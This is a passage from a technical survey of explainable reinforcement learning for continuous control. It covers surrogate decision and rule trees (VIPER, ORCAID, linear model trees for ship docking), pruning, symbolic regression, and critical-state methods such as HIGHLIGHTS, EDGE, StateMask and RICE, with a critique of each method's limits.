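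The theorem is of limited practical use, so the evidence for VIPER is that its trees work in practice. Like DAgger's guarantee, the theorem doesn't cover decision trees. The number of rounds it requires also grows with the square of both the episode length and the largest weight. For 1,000 steps and a largest weight of 100, that is on the order of ten billion rounds.

Small trees also make it possible to prove things about how a policy behaves. In the simplified Pong, the ball and paddle move in straight lines and the tree's action is constant within each region, so a solver can check every possible start at once. Bastani and colleagues found a start from which their tree lost the ball, and they fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer. The swinging pole doesn't move in straight lines, so their check of whether it stays up uses a linear approximation and covers only ten steps.

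### What breaks with continuous actions

Computing VIPER's weights for the half-cheetah would require searching for the worst combination of six torques in every state of the table. Trying only the 64 combinations that drive every joint at full strength is quick, but the worst action may not be among them. A learned Q-function is also probably unreliable for very bad actions, because a well-trained agent rarely tries them.

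VIPER weights each state by the return lost through the worst action, which is probably the wrong measure for a tree that outputs torques. Such a tree usually misses by a little, whereas a tree that picks from a list of moves may pick the worst one by mistake. Suppose a full-strength push in the wrong direction lowers the return by 100 in one state and 20 in another, while an error of 0.1 lowers it by nothing in the first and 5 in the second. VIPER would draw the first state five times as often, although small errors matter only in the second. A better weight would be the return lost through an error of the size the surrogate typically makes.

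Some training algorithms don't learn a Q-function at all. In that case Bastani and colleagues use log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action. This works for a list of moves if each has some probability. Policies with continuous actions usually add Gaussian noise to an average action μ(s), which for one torque gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2} + c$$

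where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c doesn't depend on the action. The expression falls without limit as the torque moves away from the average, so it has no minimum and the weight is infinite in every state.

Limiting the torque to between −1 and 1 makes the weight finite but not useful. The least likely torque is then the limit farther from the average, and the weight is (1 + |μ|)²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1 in every state, this is 50 when the average torque is 0 and 200 when it is 1 or −1. The weight therefore depends only on the size of the average torque, and a state where the robot needs a small, precise correction to avoid a fall could get one of the lowest weights. A deterministic policy doesn't assign probabilities to torques, so the weight can't be calculated this way. *ORCAID* compares its method with decision trees trained using VIPER's DAgger loop without the weights.

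### Three trees and one curve

Continuous actions also require a different kind of leaf. Suppose a car is approaching a wall. Its controller observes the distance d and the speed v, both scaled to between 0 and 1, and outputs a command between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so suppose the car can just stop in time when d = v². A smooth controller might output d − v², which is zero on this curve. A switching controller might brake fully when d < v² and accelerate fully when d > v².

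A regression tree tests one input at a time and outputs a constant in each leaf, so it divides the states into rectangles. Keeping the error below about 0.03 for the smooth controller takes at least 1,024 leaves, because the command can vary by no more than about 0.06 within a rectangle. For the switching controller, the rectangles only have to approximate the curve with a staircase. With 25 steps, and thus 50 leaves, about 1% of the states end up on the wrong side of the staircase.

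A linear model tree uses the same kind of tests but has a linear formula in each leaf. Two leaves are enough for the smooth controller. The command is d − 0.5v + 0.03 if the speed is at most 0.5, and d − 1.5v + 0.53 otherwise. Linear leaves help little with the switching controller, because a linear formula can't jump and the tree still needs the staircase of splits.

An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, as in "is d − v less than −0.25?", so its cuts can be diagonal. Three such cuts, each touching the curve at one point, give a tree with four leaves that misclassifies only 0.9% of the states. In all of those states the car should brake but doesn't, so the tree could be unsafe despite its low error rate.

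| | Leaves for the smooth controller | Leaves for the switching controller |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | 1,024 | about 50 |
| Linear model tree | 2 | about 50 |
| Oblique tree with linear leaves | 2 | 4 |

Diagonal cuts are harder to read, since the sum of a distance and a speed has no obvious physical meaning. They are also harder to find. A table of 40,000 half-cheetah states allows at most 680,000 cuts that each use a single input, but there are about 5 × 10⁶³ ways to choose 17 states and put a plane through them.

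### Docking a ship

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, explained a neural network that docks a simulated ship from up to 400 metres away in a model of Trondheim harbour. The network gives five commands, which set the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters at the back and the force of a fixed sideways thruster at the front. Its nine inputs are the ship's position relative to the berth (two numbers), its heading error, three velocities, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and a flag for contact with an obstacle. A linear model tree that approximates the network runs alongside it and supplies explanations in real time.

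The researchers chose single-input questions to keep the tree readable. They limited the number of leaves instead of the depth, so that the tree could have more questions where the behaviour was complicated. The greedy algorithm always takes the split that looks best at the moment, so it can miss a good split that only becomes available after a poor one. Small random changes to the thresholds gave a different tree on each attempt, so they could try several. They started from random states, let the tree steer the ship, and added states from the runs that failed.

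The resulting tree had 681 leaves. Over 1,000 test episodes, its average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each command's range, or about 16 kN for the first thruster's force and 17 degrees for its angle. When the tree steered the ship, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network. In most episodes where only the tree failed, the two paths were very similar up to the collision. The paths differed most in the episodes where the network failed, which are the ones an investigator would most want to understand.

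Gjærum and colleagues call this tree decomposable but not simulatable. A model is decomposable if a person can understand each of its parts, and simulatable if a person can comprehend it as a whole. Each decision takes 5 to 15 comparisons and one linear formula per command, which a patient reader can follow. The whole tree has 681 leaves with five formulas each. Each formula has nine coefficients and a constant, so the formulas contain about 34,000 numbers in total. That is fewer than the network's 166,000 or so, but still far too many for a person to comprehend as a whole.

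### Why the importance scores depend on zero

To explain a command, the docking study takes the linear formula in the current leaf and scores each input by

$$I_f = \frac{a_f x_f}{\sum_j |a_j x_j|}$$

where x_f is the value of input f and a_f is its coefficient. The formula is quick to compute, but it depends on where each measurement has its zero. Suppose a leaf sets the force to 2x − ψ, the ship is x = 10 metres from the berth, and its heading error ψ is 5 degrees. The two products are 20 and −5, so the distance scores 80% and the heading −20%. If the controller receives the compass heading instead, and the correct heading is 90 degrees, ψ becomes 95 and the formula gains a constant of 90. The force is the same in every state, but the distance now scores 17% and the heading −83%.

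This weakens one of the study's checks. Near the berth, the obstacle inputs got the highest scores. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct because those inputs were changing while the position was almost constant. But the position is measured from the berth, so its score has to be close to zero there, even if a small displacement would change the command a great deal. Subtracting each input's average from x_f before multiplying would remove the dependence on where zero is set. The product would then be the input's SHAP score for a linear formula with independent removal, though the reader would still have to know which states were averaged.

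The scores also don't reflect the questions that led to the leaf. If the heading determines which leaf applies but doesn't appear in the leaf's formula, its score is zero. A leaf with a constant command gives no scores, and the scores can jump when the ship crosses from one leaf to another.

### Commands that work together

A thruster's force and angle mean little on their own. If the force is zero, the angle has no effect on the ship. Two rear thrusters that push with 10 kN each, one angled 60 degrees to the left and the other 60 degrees to the right, drive the ship straight ahead with 10 kN. Two thrusters at 5 kN that point straight back do the same. Someone who asks only why the first thruster turned 60 degrees will look for a reason to move sideways that doesn't exist.

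In a longer paper, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) therefore also compared the total force and turning moment from the network and the tree. For a display meant for sailors, they added up the sizes of each input's scores over all five commands and grouped the inputs into four categories: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The display is quick to read but no longer shows in which direction an input pushed a command. They did not test it with sailors.

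The longer paper also made the trees more accurate by fixing the order in which splits could use the inputs. The first splits could use only the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, later ones the obstacle, and the last ones the velocities. A tree with 312 leaves then had average errors between 1.3% and 2.2%, and one with only 100 leaves stayed below 2.7%. On the same test data, a tree with 467 leaves and no fixed order had errors between 3.8% and 7.8%. Restricting a greedy algorithm can help because it prevents early splits that reduce the error at first but don't lead to a better tree. But the researchers chose the order from their knowledge of ship guidance, and another robot would need its own. They consider even the tree with 100 leaves too large to be simulatable.

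Each of these trees uses the same questions to set all five commands. A 2023 follow-up by the same group compared several ways of building such trees for robots and found that shared trees are important for capturing commands that depend on each other. This may be because separate trees can combine commands wrongly. For example, a thruster force of 50 kN at 90 degrees pushes the ship the same way as −50 kN at −90 degrees, and a policy might switch from one to the other. If separate trees for force and angle switch at slightly different points, the states in between get 50 kN at −90 degrees, a full push in the wrong direction. A shared tree changes both at once. *Machine learning in robotics*, a thesis that collects the docking papers, stresses that the explanations are valid only to the extent that the tree resembles the network. That resemblance has to include the forces that coupled commands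 produce together.

### How ORCAID finds its rules

*ORCAID* combines oblique cuts with linear leaves and shares each cut among all the torques. It judges a cut by fitting a linear formula for every torque on each side and averaging the squared errors, with each side weighted by its number of states. Since it can't try every cut, it searches in stages:

1. It compresses the states with principal component analysis, which replaces the inputs with a smaller set of combinations that capture most of the variation.
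2. It repeatedly picks as many random states as there are compressed dimensions, places a plane through them, and keeps the plane with the lowest error.
3. If the error is still too high, it improves the plane with differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters a population of candidates.
4. It translates the result back into the original inputs.

A branch of the tree stops growing when a linear formula fits well enough, when too few states remain, or when it reaches a maximum depth. ORCAID then removes an input from a leaf's formula if its coefficient is tiny or if removing it barely increases the error.

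The last step merges neighbouring regions. In the switching car controller example, three of the four leaves of the oblique tree output "brake", so the single rule "brake if any of the three conditions holds" can replace them. With continuous actions, two leaves almost never have identical formulas, so ORCAID fits a new formula to both regions together. It merges them if the error stays below a limit, or if the error in each region rises by less than 5%.

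For the car in the valley, this produced a policy with two rules that earned the same return as the network:

- If any of three linear conditions on position and velocity holds, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4.
- Otherwise, it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

The position x and the velocity v are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first formula is therefore always positive and the second always negative, so one rule pushes the car right and the other pushes it left. Almost all of the strategy is in the three conditions that decide when to switch between them.

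### Results on nine tasks

The ORCAID paper compares its method with three others, all using the same sampling settings and DAgger. The first is a plain regression tree. The second, Cubist, builds a separate list of rules for each torque, and each rule has single-input conditions and a linear formula. The third, RuleFit, takes conditions from decision trees and uses them as on/off inputs, alongside the original inputs, in a single linear formula per torque. The table gives the return ratio, with the size of the surrogate in brackets. Size is roughly the number of coefficients and conditions.

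| | ORCAID | Plain tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) | 82% (61) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) | 60% (43) |
| Lunar lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) | 79% (137) |
| Pole on a cart | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) | 78% (61) |
| Double pole on a cart | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) | 7% (94) |
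| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) | 42% (212) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) | 87% (109) |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) | 85% (287) |
| Half-cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) | 46% (721) |

ORCAID is clearly the best choice for the double pole, where tiny errors topple the poles, and it gets good returns with few numbers on most of the smaller tasks. It is less convincing on the two running robots. On the hopper, RuleFit is less than half the size and its return is within the margin of error of ORCAID's. A smaller ORCAID model of about 300 numbers reached 83%, so the two methods are about equal.

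On the half-cheetah, ORCAID and Cubist perform about equally well at similar sizes. ORCAID earned 75% of the network's return with about 2,000 numbers, and Cubist earned 77% with about 2,200. The table shows ORCAID using less than half as many numbers as Cubist, but each entry is for the size at which that method's test error stopped improving. The summary gives 78% for ORCAID's largest half-cheetah model, but the detailed results give 84% for a model of the same depth and size.

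The sizes of the plain trees also need correcting. The researchers counted one unit per input for every leaf, plus the leaf's depth, but a half-cheetah leaf contains six constants, and neighbouring leaves share most of their questions. Counting the constants and thresholds directly would give roughly 1,300 to 2,000 numbers for the half-cheetah tree, fewer than ORCAID's 3,215. On the pendulum, the corrected size of the plain tree is about 400 numbers, still far more than ORCAID's 59. ORCAID is therefore smaller than plain trees on small problems but not on the largest one, where its advantage is a higher return.

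The half-cheetah results for different depths show how much readability costs:

| Maximum depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the rules | 101 | 219 | 478 | 1,011 | 2,019 | 3,215 |
| Return ratio | 18% | 32% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 84% |

Two rules with 101 numbers might be readable, but they earn less than a fifth of the network's return. The largest rule set is about 40 times smaller than the network, which has about 129,000 coefficients, but a person who spent five seconds on each number in the rule set would still need four and a half hours to read it. The ORCAID paper says that problems with more inputs and outputs than the half-cheetah may require reducing the dimension first.

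Computing time is a minor concern. For the car in the valley, fitting took 5 seconds for the plain tree, 10 for RuleFit, 20 for ORCAID and 40 for Cubist. For the half-cheetah, it took 15 seconds for the plain tree, 2 minutes for RuleFit, 30 minutes for ORCAID and 22 minutes for Cubist.

### What the language-model judges preferred

The researchers had six language models judge how explainable the rules were, and left tests with people for later. They gave each model a description of the task and two surrogates, but not the surrogates' returns. The model scored both surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, such as whether the regions matched physical regimes and how easy a failure would be to trace, and then picked a winner.

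On the seven easier tasks, every judge preferred ORCAID to the plain tree. On the pendulum, ORCAID averaged 4.0 and the plain tree 1.7, and one judge described the plain tree as a memorised lookup table. On the two hardest tasks, ORCAID lost its lead, scoring 2.6 against the plain tree's 2.8 on the hopper and 2.6 against 3.0 on the half-cheetah. The judges split evenly on the winner of both. The researchers call the half-cheetah comparison unfair because the plain tree performs much worse. That is a reasonable argument against using the plain tree as a surrogate, but the judges were assessing readability and saw no advantage for ORCAID on these two tasks.

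A method's scores also seem to depend on what it is compared with. ORCAID averaged 2.6 on the half-cheetah when compared with the plain tree but 3.5 when compared with Cubist. If the judges saw the same ORCAID rules both times, they were partly scoring them relative to the other method's rules. Nobody has checked whether people would agree with the judges.

### Using the rules to find weaknesses

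A surrogate that is too crude to replace the network can still help find faults in it. ORCAID mirrored the conditions of some rules, for example by reversing the sign of a joint angle, and let the mirrored rules override the network wherever they applied. If the return rose, the network had been acting poorly in those states. On the hopper, mirroring rules from a tree with a single cut raised the return in six of nine runs, by up to 5.8%.

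The researchers suggest that such a gain may mean the network has not fully learned a symmetry of the robot, but the test doesn't establish this. In their swimmer example, they reversed one joint angle and kept the torque formulas, whereas a true mirror image would reverse every angle, sideways velocity and torque. The higher return shows that the override helped in those states, but the cause could be something other than an unlearned symmetry.

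### Pruning

Another way to get a short list of rules is to grow a large tree and cut it back. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their method runs the tree in the simulator, counts how often each node is used, removes a batch of the least-used nodes, and measures the return again. If the return has dropped too far below its previous level, or below a fixed minimum, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. This isolates the few nodes whose removal would lower the return too much. The record of accepted cuts shows how much each one lowered the return.

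On the continuous lunar lander, the network earned a return of 262 and the full tree earned 237. A tree pruned to 32 leaves earned 206, or 78% of the network's return, but one with 116 leaves from the same pruning sequence earned only 138. Returns varied by 90 or more from episode to episode, so some of these differences may be chance. Picking the best tree from a long sequence of noisy results also makes it look better than it is.

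Pruning can't fix a poor starting tree. For the half-cheetah, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned 5,023 before any pruning, compared with the network's 8,898. Ringer and Tokic attribute the gap to the limit on the number of leaves. Each leaf outputs a constant torque, while the torques in a stride change continuously, so removing leaves can only make the approximation coarser.

Relying on visit counts is risky too, because some rarely used nodes are crucial. Ringer and Tokic recognise this, so they check the return after every cut. The check works for an emergency that comes up in most test runs. But if a robot needs a recovery move only once in 10,000 episodes, that move will probably never come up in a few hundred test episodes, and the method will remove the rule for it.

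Pruning a surrogate tree can also bring it closer to the original. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard (2024) fitted trees with linear leaves to an agent's Q-values. Cutting the trees back after growing them brought their predictions closer to the agent's, probably because the deepest branches had fitted quirks of the sample. Stopping the trees' growth early made little difference or had mixed effects.

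### Formulas instead of trees

The smooth car controller needs 1,024 constant leaves or two linear ones, but the formula d − v² describes it exactly. Symbolic regression looks for such formulas. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025), which concerns the physics of robots instead of their controllers, defines it as a search over expressions built from inputs, constants and operations such as addition, division and sine. Both the form of the expression and its constants are unknown. A typical objective is

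$$\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\text{size}(f)$$

For a policy, x_i would be a recorded state and y_i one of the torques the policy outputs in that state. λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up for a shorter formula.

The number of candidate formulas grows quickly with the number of inputs. With two inputs to choose from, there are about 115,000 ways to write an expression that contains five input symbols and uses only the four basic operations and no constants. With 17 inputs there are about 5 billion, although many are equivalent. The half-cheetah would need six formulas, and its switches between phases of the stride are awkward to express without conditions.

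In 2018, Hein, Udluft and Runkler applied this idea to policies with continuous states and actions. They used genetic programming, which improves a population of candidate formulas by recombining and altering the best ones. *ORCAID* describes the results as interpretable but limited to simpler problems. A short formula also needs to be tested on states outside the sample. If it divides by an input that was never close to zero in the data, it may fit every recorded state and still output a very large torque when that input approaches zero.

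## Finding the moments that decided the outcome

Rules and attribution scores can explain any step of an episode, but they don't show which steps are worth explaining. The half-cheetah's policy outputs six torques at each of an episode's 1,000 steps, and many of these 6,000 commands could have been slightly different without much effect on the return. Finding the important commands by watching recordings is slow, because 500 episodes last almost seven hours and a decisive push may take a twentieth of a second. Several methods therefore search for critical states automatically.

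### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by how much the choice of action matters there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A driver's choice between two equally fast routes to the same place has a score near zero. The choice at a motorway exit has a high score because missing the exit causes a long delay. VIPER weights its training states by a similar gap.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the policy in a simulator and keeps short clips around the states with the highest scores. In the experiments, it chose five clips of 40 steps each from 50 simulated games of Pac-Man. Participants watched clips of different agents and picked one to play on their behalf. They chose the better agent significantly more often after watching these clips than after random clips or the first clips of a game. A variant that avoids near-duplicate clips improved their choices further. The formula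 is still in use, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

Pac-Man has at most four moves, so the score requires at most four Q-values, and the agent has probably tried each of those moves many times. Amir and Amir warn that the score is sensitive to the number of possible actions, which is infinite when the actions are continuous torques.

### What goes wrong when the gap is sampled

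One workaround is to score each state by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values among randomly drawn torques, but the score then depends on how many torques the analyst draws. Suppose that in every state, 0.1% of the possible actions lower the return by 100 and all others are equally good, so the states are equally critical. With 100 samples per state, about 10% of the states have a harmful action in their sample and score 100, while the rest score zero, so chance determines the ranking. With 10,000 samples, practically every state scores 100, so the states are practically tied.

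The second result is correct according to the formula but not useful. A car at motorway speed would crash at almost any moment if the driver turned the wheel fully, so almost every moment counts as critical. A continuous range of actions includes commands that no sensible controller would give, whereas the moves in a game are usually all ones a player might make.

Errors in the Q-function increase the gap further, because taking the maximum selects for overestimates and taking the minimum selects for underestimates. If all actions are equally good but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the average gap is 21 for four actions, 50 for 100 and 65 for 1,000. Real errors are not independent, since similar torques get similar estimates, but they are probably larger for actions that the agent never tried in training. Running the simulator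 instead avoids these errors, but testing 100 actions in each of the half-cheetah's 1,000 steps, and following each to the end of the episode, takes about 50 million simulator steps.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a version of the score that subtracts the second-best Q-value instead of the worst. Disastrous commands no longer inflate the score, but now it is too small. The best torque nearly always has a neighbour that is almost as good, so the gap between their Q-values shrinks towards zero as more torques are sampled.

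Subtracting the average Q-value works better because an average converges with more samples. In the example with the disastrous actions, the gap approaches 0.1 in every state, which correctly shows that the states are equally critical. LazyMDP, an earlier method, uses this gap. It still needs a reliable Q-function, and the analyst has to decide which actions to average over.

### EDGE

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) needs only recorded episodes with their states, actions and final rewards, not Q-values. It trains a model to predict the final reward from the recording, and the model is built so that a person can read off how much each step contributed to the prediction.

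A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, first turns each state and action into a short list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then reduces each step to one number. It takes into account how similar the steps are to each other and how similar whole episodes are. Finally, a linear formula predicts the reward:

$$y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t + \text{noise}$$

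Here f_t is the number for step t, and its weight w_t is the step's importance.

In the basic version, the weights are the same for all episodes. This makes sense if step 10 means roughly the same thing in every episode, as it might in the opening of a game. But in a half-cheetah run, step 300 may be a landing in one episode and a take-off in the next. To handle this, Guo and colleagues suggest either looking for steps in the episode that correlate strongly with the important ones or letting a small network choose separate weights for each episode.

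The computation needed for an exact result also grows with the cube of the number of recorded steps. For 500 half-cheetah episodes, the model would need a 500,000 by 500,000 matrix. EDGE therefore summarises the data with a much smaller set of representative points.

A more basic problem is that a step can predict the outcome without having caused it. If a robot trips at step 400 and is lying on the ground at step 420, the later state may be the better predictor of a low return, although nothing the robot did at that point mattered. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) also predicts the return, in this case from video, and then masks parts of the input to find critical states. Masking a recording shows which parts of it the prediction depends on, but the robot's success may not have depended on them.

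### StateMask

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, test the effect of actions directly by replacing some of them. They train a second network, the mask, to find out when the policy's action can be random without changing the return. The method works as follows:

1. Run the original policy for 500 episodes and calculate its average return.
2. Start new episodes. At each step, the original policy proposes an action and the mask outputs 0 or 1.
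3. If the mask outputs 0, carry out the proposed action. If it outputs 1, carry out a random action instead.
4. Adjust the mask by reinforcement learning so that the return stays close to the original average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. After training, use the mask's probability of keeping the action in a state as that state's importance.

The original policy stays fixed throughout. The objective is

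$$\min_\theta \big|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi)\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[m] \ge c$$

where π is the original policy, π_θ is the same policy with some actions replaced, η is the expected return, and m is the mask's output. The condition requires the mask to replace at least a share c of the actions. Without it, a mask that never replaced anything would be a perfect solution.

This design suits continuous control. The mask makes one yes-or-no choice per step, whether the robot has one motor or 17, and nobody has to search for the best or worst torque. The method doesn't need a Q-function or access to the inside of the policy. Since training averages over many random actions, a rare disastrous command has only a small effect on the result.

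The method needs a simulator and many runs. Training the mask took 20 million steps for the two humanoid tasks described below. The method also draws its random actions uniformly from the whole range. For the car on the motorway, such steering would be dangerous at almost any moment, so the mask might still mark most of the journey as critical. Adding moderate noise to the policy's own action would be a more realistic disturbance.

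### How well StateMask did on continuous tasks

Three of the ten test tasks have continuous actions. In two of them, the policy controls a humanoid robot with 380 inputs and 17 commands. The robot has to run past a blocker in one task and score a penalty against a goalkeeper in the other. The third task is the pendulum, with three inputs and one command. Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE, LazyMDP and Value-max, which ranks states by their expected return.

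To measure fidelity, they took the longest unbroken sequence among the steps that a method ranked highest. They replayed the episode up to that point, used random actions for the length of the sequence, and then let the policy finish. The score is

$$F = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the sequence, and L is the length of the episode. If random actions in 5% of an episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is 2.3. If it takes half the episode to do this, the score is 0.

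StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten tasks. Its mask learns where random actions change the return, and the fidelity test measures how much they change it. The result therefore only shows that the mask learned its objective well, not that the same steps would matter under smaller or more plausible errors.

Another experiment attacked the agent at the steps each method ranked highest. The table gives the drop in win rate (in percentage points) for the two humanoids and the drop in return for the pendulum.

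| | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, 10% of steps attacked | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Runner, 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Penalty taker, 10% | 10.5 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Penalty taker, 30% | 37.3 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Pendulum, 10% | 59 | 256 | 135 | 571 |
| Pendulum, 30% | 201 | 564 | 373 | 796 |

StateMask is far ahead on the pendulum and somewhat ahead on the runner with 10% of steps attacked. For the penalty taker, its lead over LazyMDP is much smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. With 30% of steps attacked, three of the methods do about equally well on both humanoids. The comparison has no baseline of randomly chosen steps, so it's unclear how much of the damage depends on choosing the right ones.

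The steps that StateMask picked out look sensible. They are the moments when the runner dodges the blocker, the moments around the penalty taker's kick, and the steps when the pendulum is near upright. Once the ball is in the air, the kicker's actions no longer matter. In a survey of 41 people, when the agent was nearly optimal, 71% said that StateMask's highlights in penalty videos matched their intuition best. When the agent was weaker, 59% said so. Agreement with intuition is a weak test, though, since an explanation is most useful when it reveals something people didn't expect.

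The probabilities may mean less than the ranking. In all three continuous tasks, the researchers gave zero weight to the mask's reward for replacing actions. Training then pushes the mask to keep actions that matter but puts little pressure on it to replace the others, so the scores of unimportant steps may largely reflect the network's initialization.

Cheng and colleagues also point out that the effects of important steps can cancel out. If replacing a good action lowers the return by 10 and replacing a mistake raises it by 10, the mask can replace both without changing the total, so both look unimportant. Similarly, if a robot can correct a lean at either of two neighbouring steps, the mask needs to keep only one of them, and the choice may be arbitrary.

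### RICE

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplified the training of the mask and used the critical states to improve the policy. Their mask tries to get the highest possible return, plus a small bonus α for every action it replaces:

$$R'_t = R_t + \alpha\, m_t$$

This is equivalent to staying close to the original return if replacing actions can never raise the return. Cheng and colleagues prove that it can't, assuming that in every state a random action is, on average, no better than the policy's. The simpler objective reduced training time by an average of 16.8%. On the half-cheetah, training on 300,000 samples took 22 minutes instead of 26. Fidelity was similar to StateMask's and higher than that of randomly chosen steps.

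The assumption is doubtful for a policy that makes mistakes, which is the kind RICE is meant to improve. If the policy does something harmful in some state, a random action may be better, so the mask will replace the harmful action and give the mistake a low importance score. In the StateMask experiments, a nearly identical objective had already produced lower fidelity on weak agents. With the weaker penalty taker, the masked agent's return differed from the original by 7.5% under that objective, compared with 5.3% under StateMask's own.

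The bonus may also be too small to separate critical states from the rest. The RICE experiments used values of α between 0.0001 and 0.01, so replacing all 1,000 half-cheetah actions would earn at most 10, compared with a return of about 2,000. If a random torque typically lowers the return by more than 0.01, the best mask keeps nearly every action, and almost every state counts as critical. The ranking would then depend only on small differences between the scores.

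To improve a policy, RICE continues training it from a mixture of normal starting states and critical states, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table compares this with ordinary further training and with a version of RICE that replaces the critical states with randomly chosen ones. The car has continuous commands for steering and for acceleration and braking.

| Return | Before | Ordinary further training | RICE with random states | RICE with critical states |
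|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Simulated car | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

On the half-cheetah, random states gave 94% of the improvement that critical states gave, and ordinary further training did just as well as random states. Random states gave between 86% and 94% on the other three robots, but only 21% on the car. This is probably because a running robot repeats the same stride, so no step stands out, whereas a drive can depend on one decision. In one example, the car crossed two lanes and hit another vehicle. RICE marked the lane change as critical, and after further training the car took a different path and avoided the collision.

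The half-cheetah result may not apply to a well-trained runner. The policy started with a return of about 2,000, while the one Yasui and colleagues studied earned more than 9,600. A fast robot can stumble in ways a slow one can't, so its critical states might be more distinct.

### Newer work

Few researchers have built directly on these methods. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) lists StateMask's heavy use of compute and limited exploration as weaknesses, and extends the idea to several agents that share information about masked states.

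In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) look for important stretches of behaviour instead of single steps. They tested their method only in simulation, on the half-cheetah, the four-legged Ant and the swimmer, all with continuous actions. Each robot has two objectives, such as speed and saving energy, and the user sets how much each one counts.

TREX records 25 episodes and cuts them into overlapping segments of 20 steps, or one second for the half-cheetah. A network turns each segment into a list of numbers, and k-means groups similar segments. TREX then trains one new policy to imitate all the recordings, and others that each learn from the recordings without one of the groups. If leaving out a group changes the return, the behaviour in that group mattered.

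When speed and energy had equal weight, the half-cheetah's segments formed three groups. Leaving out the first group raised the speed return by 34% and lowered the energy return by 15%, while leaving out the third lowered the speed return by 29% and raised the energy return by 11%. In the videos, the first group shows short, slow hops and the third shows long strides, which fits these results. When speed had three times the weight of energy, the segments formed six groups, and leaving out any one of them changed neither return by more than 5%.

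A person can name the groups after watching them, but the effects are measured on newly trained policies, which don't always behave like the original. In one swimmer setting, the policy trained on all the recordings earned a 36% higher return for speed than the original, while leaving out a group changed that return by at most 28%. Rajapakse and colleagues also report only one return for each policy, and don't report how much it would vary if they repeated the training. They acknowledge that the imitation is imperfect and that the method needs more computation as the number of groups grows.

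### When an action mattered, but not why

None of these methods explains why the policy chose its action. StateMask can find the moment of the kick, but it can't determine whether the goalkeeper's position influenced it. An analyst could calculate attribution scores for that moment, but with 380 inputs and 17 commands there would still be 6,460 of them. StateMask also randomises all 17 commands together, so its score doesn't show which joint mattered. Randomising one joint at a time would help, but it would require training a separate mask for each joint.

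Cheng and colleagues note that the policy may already take the best action in a critical state, in which case more training from that state achieves little. Luss and colleagues point out that a state with a large gap between Q-values isn't necessarily worth reaching. For example, the gap is large when Pac-Man is right next to a ghost, because one wrong move is fatal. To find out whether the policy should have acted differently, the analyst has to compare its action with specific alternatives rather than random ones.

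## Asking what a different action would have achieved

Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes and hits another vehicle. An investigator may ask how the traffic would have had to differ for the policy to keep the car in its lane, or which other commands would have avoided the crash. The answer to either question is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. The investigator can learn about the policy by finding a counterfactual state, which is an altered situation in which the policy would act differently. A counterfactual action sequence, an altered series of commands with a better outcome, mainly shows how the car and the traffic respond.

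Knowing which states would have led to a better outcome can be useless as advice, because it doesn't show whether the agent could have reached them. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that would not have crashed had it been in either neighbouring lane. Another vehicle occupied the left lane, so the car could only have moved to the right one.

### Exact answers for a taxi on a grid

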